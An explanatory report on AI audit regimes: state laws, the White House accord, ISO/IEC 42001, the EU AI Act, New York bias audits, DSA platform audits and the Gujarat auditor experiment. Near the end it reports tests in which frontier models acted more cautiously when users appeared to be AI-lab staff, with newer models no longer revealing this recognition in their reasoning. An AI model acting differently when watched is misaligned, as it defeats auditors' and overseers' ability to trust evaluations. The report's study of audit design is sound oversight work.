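California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

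California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify what they disclose. The report defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules that could soon be out of date, but accepts that California needs to strengthen its evaluation arrangements. Three of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the law: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

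The law's weakness is that a company can disclose a weak framework and comply with it fully. Disclosure still has some use, because outsiders can compare companies' frameworks and complain about the weaker ones.

Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), enacted in 2026. The act requires frontier developers to commission an independent third-party audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It also covers the auditors' access and how the results are retained and published. Developers must publish a safety framework, as in California, and update it annually.

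According to the Transparency Coalition, auditors examine a developer's internal systems to verify that the company follows its safety protocols and state law. The Coalition is a campaign group that offered input on the Illinois bill and gave evidence for two of the California measures, so it has reason to present them favourably. The audit it describes mainly checks compliance, so a company that promised only three easy tests could pass by running them, unless the law or the auditor's standards required more.

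An annual audit also can't check each model before release, because leading developers release several a year. An auditor can review the company's release decisions afterward, but that is too late to prevent harm.

California has enacted two further laws about AI auditors. SB 813 calls on the state's Government Operations Agency to bring together working groups that will write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the state's term for outside bodies that check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit.

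In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should license AI auditors and to recommend a bill. If this goes to plan, legislators will consider the recommended bill in early 2027. HB 797 doesn't require developers to do anything.

Illinois has ordered audits while California is still writing standards for auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that standards are difficult to write because it is still hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know or to predict how people will use a system, and because experts disagree about which risks matter most. The first auditors in Illinois will probably have to work out much of the method themselves. That seems better than waiting for perfect standards, as long as their reports describe what they did.

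### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

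The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the commitments the White House published after meeting the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

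There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet its commitment by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, before the auditor has reviewed any documents. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there are no penalties for missing the dates.

Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their internal standards are due, so neither side may know what the audit will cover when they agree the price. The company might then ask the new auditor to help write the standards, which might improve them but would create a self-review threat.

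Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to conduct an audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Nothing in the accord appears to stop Anthropic, for example, from naming Accenture as its auditor, even though Accenture is a major user of Anthropic's products.

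Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Some of her remedies would help firms like hers, particularly minimum qualifications for assessors and a role for accreditation. She also argues that auditing needs both technical evaluators and people experienced in checking an organisation's controls. Schellman would benefit from that too, but it fits the evidence from earlier audits that a technical test can miss a platform nobody listed and a governance review can miss a filter that doesn't work. Her criticism of the missing definitions is sound regardless of her commercial interest.

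The accord may still have some effect. A company that has publicly promised to hire an auditor by a set date will be embarrassed to miss it, and its board committee will have a reason to ask what the auditor found. If Congress or the White House later makes audits compulsory, the contracts signed in December could become the model for what counts as an audit.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

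Companies can also volunteer for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, which applies to any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI systems. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess AI risks and the effects of its systems on people, choose suitable controls, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 possible controls on subjects such as data quality and dealings with suppliers. The organisation may leave some out if it can justify doing so.

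A certification body first reviews the company's documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. Customers see the certificate and its scope, while the full audit report normally stays with the company. A company that fails loses its certificate and may lose business as a result, but this is not a legal sanction.

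The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is accurate or safe. If the hospital's vendor is certified, the certifier may have checked that the vendor has a procedure for testing new versions, and may have looked at the records of a few tests, but it won't have counted dose errors in version 4.1. The vendor also sets its own risk criteria. If it had decided that one serious error in 100 drafts was acceptable, it could follow its procedure perfectly and still release a model that makes one in 200.

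A certificate may not cover the relevant part of the company. An organisation chooses the scope of its certificate, so a vendor could certify the division that makes office software but not the one that makes the discharge assistant. The hospital should read the scope statement and then ask for test results on the version of the assistant it will use.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. It builds on a general standard for certifiers that already prohibits them from advising a client on the management system they certify. A national accreditation body can check the certifier against both standards. The two standards address some issues that the White House accord leaves open, such as who is competent to audit and which conflicts of interest are unacceptable. ISO/IEC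 42006 makes the certificate more trustworthy, but the certificate still covers a management system and is not evidence about a model.

A certificate also doesn't show that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act. Companies get a legal presumption of compliance only by applying harmonised European standards. The delay in writing these standards was one reason for postponing the rules.

### What the hospital must do

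None of the laws described here requires the hospital to commission an audit of its discharge assistant. The state laws concern developers and auditors, and the AI Act makes the provider, meaning the vendor or whoever built the assistant, responsible for conformity assessment.

Some duties already apply to the hospital. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, whatever the system's risk level. The July amendment softened this duty, and the hospital doesn't have to guarantee that any particular person reaches a given level of literacy. EU data protection law requires an impact assessment before large-scale use of health data. The hospital also remains responsible for its patients' care under ordinary medical law.

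If the assistant is a high-risk medical device, the hospital will have further duties from August 2028. The table compares these with the vendor's duties, based mainly on the European Commission's page on Article 26. Earlier sections describe the vendor's documents, logging, monitoring and risk management, so they appear only briefly here.

| Subject | The vendor, as provider | The hospital, as deployer |
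|---|---|---|
| Assessment before use | Completes the conformity assessment and documents the system | Follows the instructions for use |
| Human review | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Appoints competent, trained people with the authority and support to do so |
| Data | Checks the data used for training and testing | Makes sure that the records it feeds in suit the system's purpose, where it controls them |
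| Operation | Monitors performance across its customers | Monitors its own use and keeps the logs it controls |
| Danger | Investigates and corrects the system | Suspends use and informs the vendor and the authorities |
| Staff | Has no duty towards the hospital's staff | Tells staff and their representatives before using the system at work |

The duty to give reviewers "support" may be the most demanding. A hospital that names a clinician as reviewer but gives them no time to compare the doses has arguably breached that duty.

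A listed high-risk use would bring more duties. If the hospital bought a tool to sort emergency patients by urgency, for example, it would have to tell patients it was using the tool. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a public hospital, or a private one that provides a public service, would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and keep that assessment up to date. The hospital does this assessment itself, so it isn't an audit either.

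The hospital can also become a provider without intending to. If its IT department changes the assistant so that it proposes doses, and this makes it a high-risk system, the hospital takes on the provider's duties for the new version, including the conformity assessment. The amended Act requires the original vendor to help by sharing documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless the vendor had clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. If the vendor did specify this, the hospital would need to prepare a conformity assessment for software it didn't write, with no right under this rule to see the vendor's documents. The hospital should check the contract for such a clause before changing the assistant's purpose.

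### The regimes compared

| Regime | Status | Who is covered | What someone has to check, and who does it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of the most capable models | The provider evaluates the model; the Commission may do so too | Throughout the model's life | The Commission, on request |
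| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on the largest | No compulsory audit; developers disclose their practices and the state can verify them | At each release, with regular updates | The public and state authorities |
| EU conformity assessment, listed uses | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | The system's compliance, checked by the provider, or by a notified body for some biometric systems | Before sale and after a substantial modification | The provider, any notified body, and authorities on request |
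| EU conformity assessment, regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk products | The product's compliance, often checked by a notified body | Before sale and after a substantial modification | The provider, any notified body, and authorities on request |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Frontier developers | Safety protocols and legal compliance, checked by an independent auditor | Every year | The company and auditor, with rules on publication |
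| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026; working groups still have to write the standards | AI auditors and verification organisations | No audit of developers; the state sets standards and registers auditors | Before an auditor offers its services | The state |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026; study only | A state commission | Whether to license AI auditors | Possible bill in early 2027 | Legislators |
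| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign the safety chapter | Systemic risk, checked by outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Before release | The AI Office, through the model report |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with no penalties | Six companies | Safety controls, checked by an external auditor | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | A board committee |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Any organisation that applies | The management of AI, checked by a certification body | Every three years, with annual surveillance | Customers see the certificate, and the company sees the report |

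## Do audits work in practice?

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since 2023, and the European Union requires them for the largest online platforms, so there is now some evidence of what compulsory audits achieve. An audit can reduce harm only if it takes place, finds a real problem, and leads someone to fix it. The evidence is fairly good on whether audits take place, mixed on whether they find problems, and very thin on whether harm falls as a result. Most of this evidence concerns hiring tools and social media, not generative AI.

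### Whether audits take place

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tools. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no other government had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

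In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for these audits the way a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 had published a notice to applicants. Of the 267 then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for shops or warehouses.

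These counts can't establish that noncompliance is widespread, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors such as a recruiter's judgement. Two companies could use the same software, and only one would need an audit because its recruiters gave the score more weight than any other criterion.

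An employer with no published report may therefore use no such tool, have decided that the law doesn't apply, be keeping its audit private, or never have heard of the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many break the law. When the researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

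Employers also have a reason to keep an audit private. The law sets no limit on bias, but a report of unequal results could help an applicant sue for discrimination. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, which may be less than the cost of losing a lawsuit. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors mentioned clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

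A regulator could settle some of this by questioning employers, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reviewed the department's work up to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

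One caller got the advice to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are obeying the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate the possible violations. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

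The EU's Digital Services Act is much clearer about which services need an audit, and nearly all of them have had one. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must commission an independent audit every year and publish the report. All 19 services in the first group published reports in late 2024. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 services then covered had done so, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

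### What New York's bias audits found

The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screening tool, their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though not as proof.

Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in the published reports. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected more reports, up to November 2024, and found that 53% of 116 audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to include the audit in the 53%. The audits therefore reveal possible discrimination but may understate it, since auditors in the companion study thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the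 market fall below 0.8.

Missing data makes even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that, in the example above, another 50 applicants hadn't stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 40/150, or about 0.27, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool had passed them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the extreme case where all of those applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when the researchers assumed that those applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

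Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of those reports, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores are on average the same for every group, so a good ratio in such an audit is no evidence about the tool.

### What the EU platform audits found

In the second round of audits of the large platforms, auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion. The most common failure was not promptly telling users what had been decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this in 43% of the reports. Across all individual obligations, the share of negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second.

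KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, describes this as steady improvement. It may well be, but the results are hard to compare because four services were new to the second round and auditors' methods varied. The overall opinions are even harder to compare. X (formerly Twitter) received a negative overall opinion, despite receiving none on any single obligation, because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave the same reason for offering no overall opinion.

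The audits are weakest on the Act's most ambitious duty, assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as threats to elections or children. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures. They checked whether a platform had documented a risk assessment and linked each risk to a response. They seldom checked whether it had found the right risks. For four services under investigation by the Commission, the auditors gave no opinion on these duties because the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen.

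Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in the Act that allows auditors to skip these subjects, where outside scrutiny would be most useful. He also objects that auditors avoided interpreting the law. The accounting firm EY agreed with Meta not to offer legal interpretations, so it relied on Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. For example, Meta defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. Publishing that definition is useful, but a standard is easier for a company to meet when the company chooses it. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated in reports that they were giving no assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

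Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors tested the same three rules on four platforms.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence that the settings worked for the whole period |
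| No profiling-based adverts for users known to be minors | Reported checking how the service sorts users by age, with no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users gave | Left the detection of users' ages unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
| No adverts targeted with sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers can't select such data | Relied on a contract that made someone else responsible for the data | Checked that the system blocks forbidden keywords |

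TikTok received worse conclusions where its auditor admitted that the evidence was incomplete, while YouTube passed based on a check with no published numbers. If admitting gaps leads to a worse grade, auditors who want to keep a client have a reason to be vague. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential ones may contain better tests. They suggest that auditors test what the platform does, instead of what its documents describe, by creating simulated users, such as a 14-year-old with particular interests, and recording which adverts the platform shows them.

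One first-round auditor, FTI Consulting, was stricter. It gave X negative opinions on its systemic risk duties even though the Commission was investigating them. In one case, X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but couldn't produce it. X declined to follow the recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. As Albert points out, the Act doesn't require a company to keep its auditor, and regular rotation can protect independence, but here X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to stay silent. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but that investigation began in 2023, before FTI had published anything.

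These audits will soon apply directly to generative AI. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brings it under the Act's strictest rules from about the start of 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Auditors who give no assurance about a recommendation algorithm could easily do the same for a language model. Readers will at least be able to find the reports in a public library that Scott and Jahangir (2026) helped to build and describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. It lets people search the platforms' risk assessments and audits across companies and years. New York, by contrast, has no central register, and some employers have overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

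### Two pilots, and what audits cost

In the two pilots in *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid and colleagues were freer to look for whatever might go wrong than they would be in a legal audit, which tends to follow the wording of the law. The pilots covered two non-generative machine learning systems that belonged to members of the researchers' own consortium.

One system recommends settings for a complex safety component to engineers, who choose one and apply it by hand. The auditors found that the screen ranked the recommendations without making clear how uncertain they were or that the engineers should still use their own judgement. Nobody logged which setting the engineers chose, so nobody could tell whether they just took the top one, much as the hospital's clinicians used "confirm all". The auditors proposed keeping a log and sometimes shuffling the list, to see whether engineers still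 picked the first item when a better one was further down. They also wanted the developers to write down what level of performance would be acceptable. The system was almost ready for the market, and the auditors couldn't examine some of the data and models from its development because they were no longer accessible.

The other system was the computer vision of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises. It monitors the patient's face and stops the exercise if it detects pain. The auditors asked the team to document its data and models and to show that recording patients' faces and movements complied with data protection law. GARMI was still a research project, and its data and models weren't yet available, so the auditors couldn't determine how often the system misses pain.

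One audit therefore came too late to get some of the evidence, and the other came too early. Both found gaps that the developers could fix, which is a reasonable result for a pilot, but neither measured how often the system fails or showed that anyone became safer.

Benbouzid and colleagues observed, without giving prices, that leaving an audit until the end greatly increases the cost of compliance, because by then it is hard to trace a failure to its cause. They suggest matching the depth of the audit to the risk and reserving the most expensive kind, in which auditors work alongside developers at every stage, for high-risk systems.

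METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to answer mainly one question. The UK AI Security Institute's search for planted flaws in five models took up to 240 hours. An audit that covered every important risk at a leading generative AI developer would therefore take far more work than a New York bias audit, which can consist of a few tables. Poor reporting also makes more work for readers. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the New York audits and copying their results into a usable form.

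### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that better audits can reduce harm comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. The auditors had therefore passed at least 88% of the plants that were over the limit.

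Duflo and colleagues tested whether different incentives would change this in a two-year experiment. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For plants in the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies checked a random sample of the auditors' reports. In the second year, auditors in the treatment group could also earn a bonus for accuracy, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes.

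The auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully and passed fewer plants that were over the limit. The plants then cut their pollution. Because the trial was randomised, the new arrangements very probably caused the difference. But the trial combined several changes, so it can't show how much the random assignment of auditors, central payment or checks each achieved. Plants in the control group had audits too, so the trial compared good audits with bad ones rather than with none.

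The lesson about incentives should also apply to AI, because an auditor who depends on a client for the next contract has a reason to be lenient whether the client makes chemicals or chatbots. Random checks could apply too. An official could recalculate a sample of New York's impact ratios from the applicants' records, and a pharmacist from another hospital could re-read 50 of the drafts an auditor had passed.

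Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. An inspector can measure particulates with an instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. A wrong dose is nearly as easy to check, but nobody has a comparable instrument for "systemic risk" or for the chance that a model will deceive its developer. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of competent auditors, and few organisations can examine a frontier model. Finally, the plants had a limit to meet, whereas New York's law sets no limit on bias, so an employer could publish an honest audit that shows bias and keep using the tool.

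The closest result for AI comes from the study of facial analysis programs, whose makers improved them after researchers published the programs' error rates for darker-skinned women. So an outside audit can lead to a better product, although accuracy on test photographs is only indirect evidence about harm. None of the studies of New York's law, the EU platform audits or the pilots compares harm with and without audits. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether New York's law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to detect. The city could find out more by copying the Gujarat design, with randomly assigned auditors for half of the employers the law covers, but it would first have to identify those employers.

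### Whether weak audits give false comfort

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because people trust a system more once it has been audited, even if the audit tested very little. When New York's law took effect, for example, one news outlet described it as making companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although it requires them only to publish figures. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed.

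Defenders of auditing reply that the fault lies in how lawmakers and companies designed these audits. The evidence supports this explanation. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when the researchers changed how they were hired, paid and checked. FTI found serious problems at X under the same law that other firms treated as a paperwork exercise. Gerchick and colleagues would also keep audits, but they want a central register, standard formats, permanent copies of old reports and tests for bias against more groups.

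But bad audit design is sometimes deliberate. According to research cited by Gerchick and colleagues, industry lobbying helped shape New York's definition of the tools covered. The law also allowed X to choose a more cautious auditor. Companies that benefit from a weak audit will probably resist a stronger one, so a better design alone isn't enough.

How much weak audits reassure people is less clear. The students who searched for New York's audits had more training than ordinary applicants and often couldn't find them, so few applicants can have been reassured by reading one. False reassurance is probably a greater danger for employers who buy a tool because it "passed", and for legislators who believe they have dealt with the problem. A weak audit does the most damage when it replaces a control that worked, as could happen if the hospital's board saw "audited" on a vendor's brochure and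 gave clinicians less time to check doses.

### Keeping up with frontier models

Even a well-designed audit can struggle to keep up with new releases. A leading developer releases a major model about every 110 days, so an audit that takes eleven weeks to answer a single question, as METR's did, could take up most of the time that the model is the company's newest.

Models may also treat auditors differently from other users. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, describes tests that the nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August 2026. Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Their behaviour differed little on average, but they tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised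 the user. Newer models no longer do, so an auditor can't detect the problem by reading what they write.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors need both random samples, which show how often known faults occur, and tests designed to provoke failures, which can reveal new ones.

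Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. This would make audits more expensive and good auditors even scarcer. He argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But auditors who work beside a company's staff become friends with them, and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

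A company's governance changes more slowly than its models, so auditors have a better chance of keeping up with it, and an auditor who already knows it can examine the next release faster. Auditors have to test the model itself from scratch for each release, so they will need to automate much of that work. As Brundage and colleagues recommend, they also need the freedom to choose their own measures and change the scope when something unexpected turns up. Without that freedom, they will fall behind even if the audit firm hires more staff.
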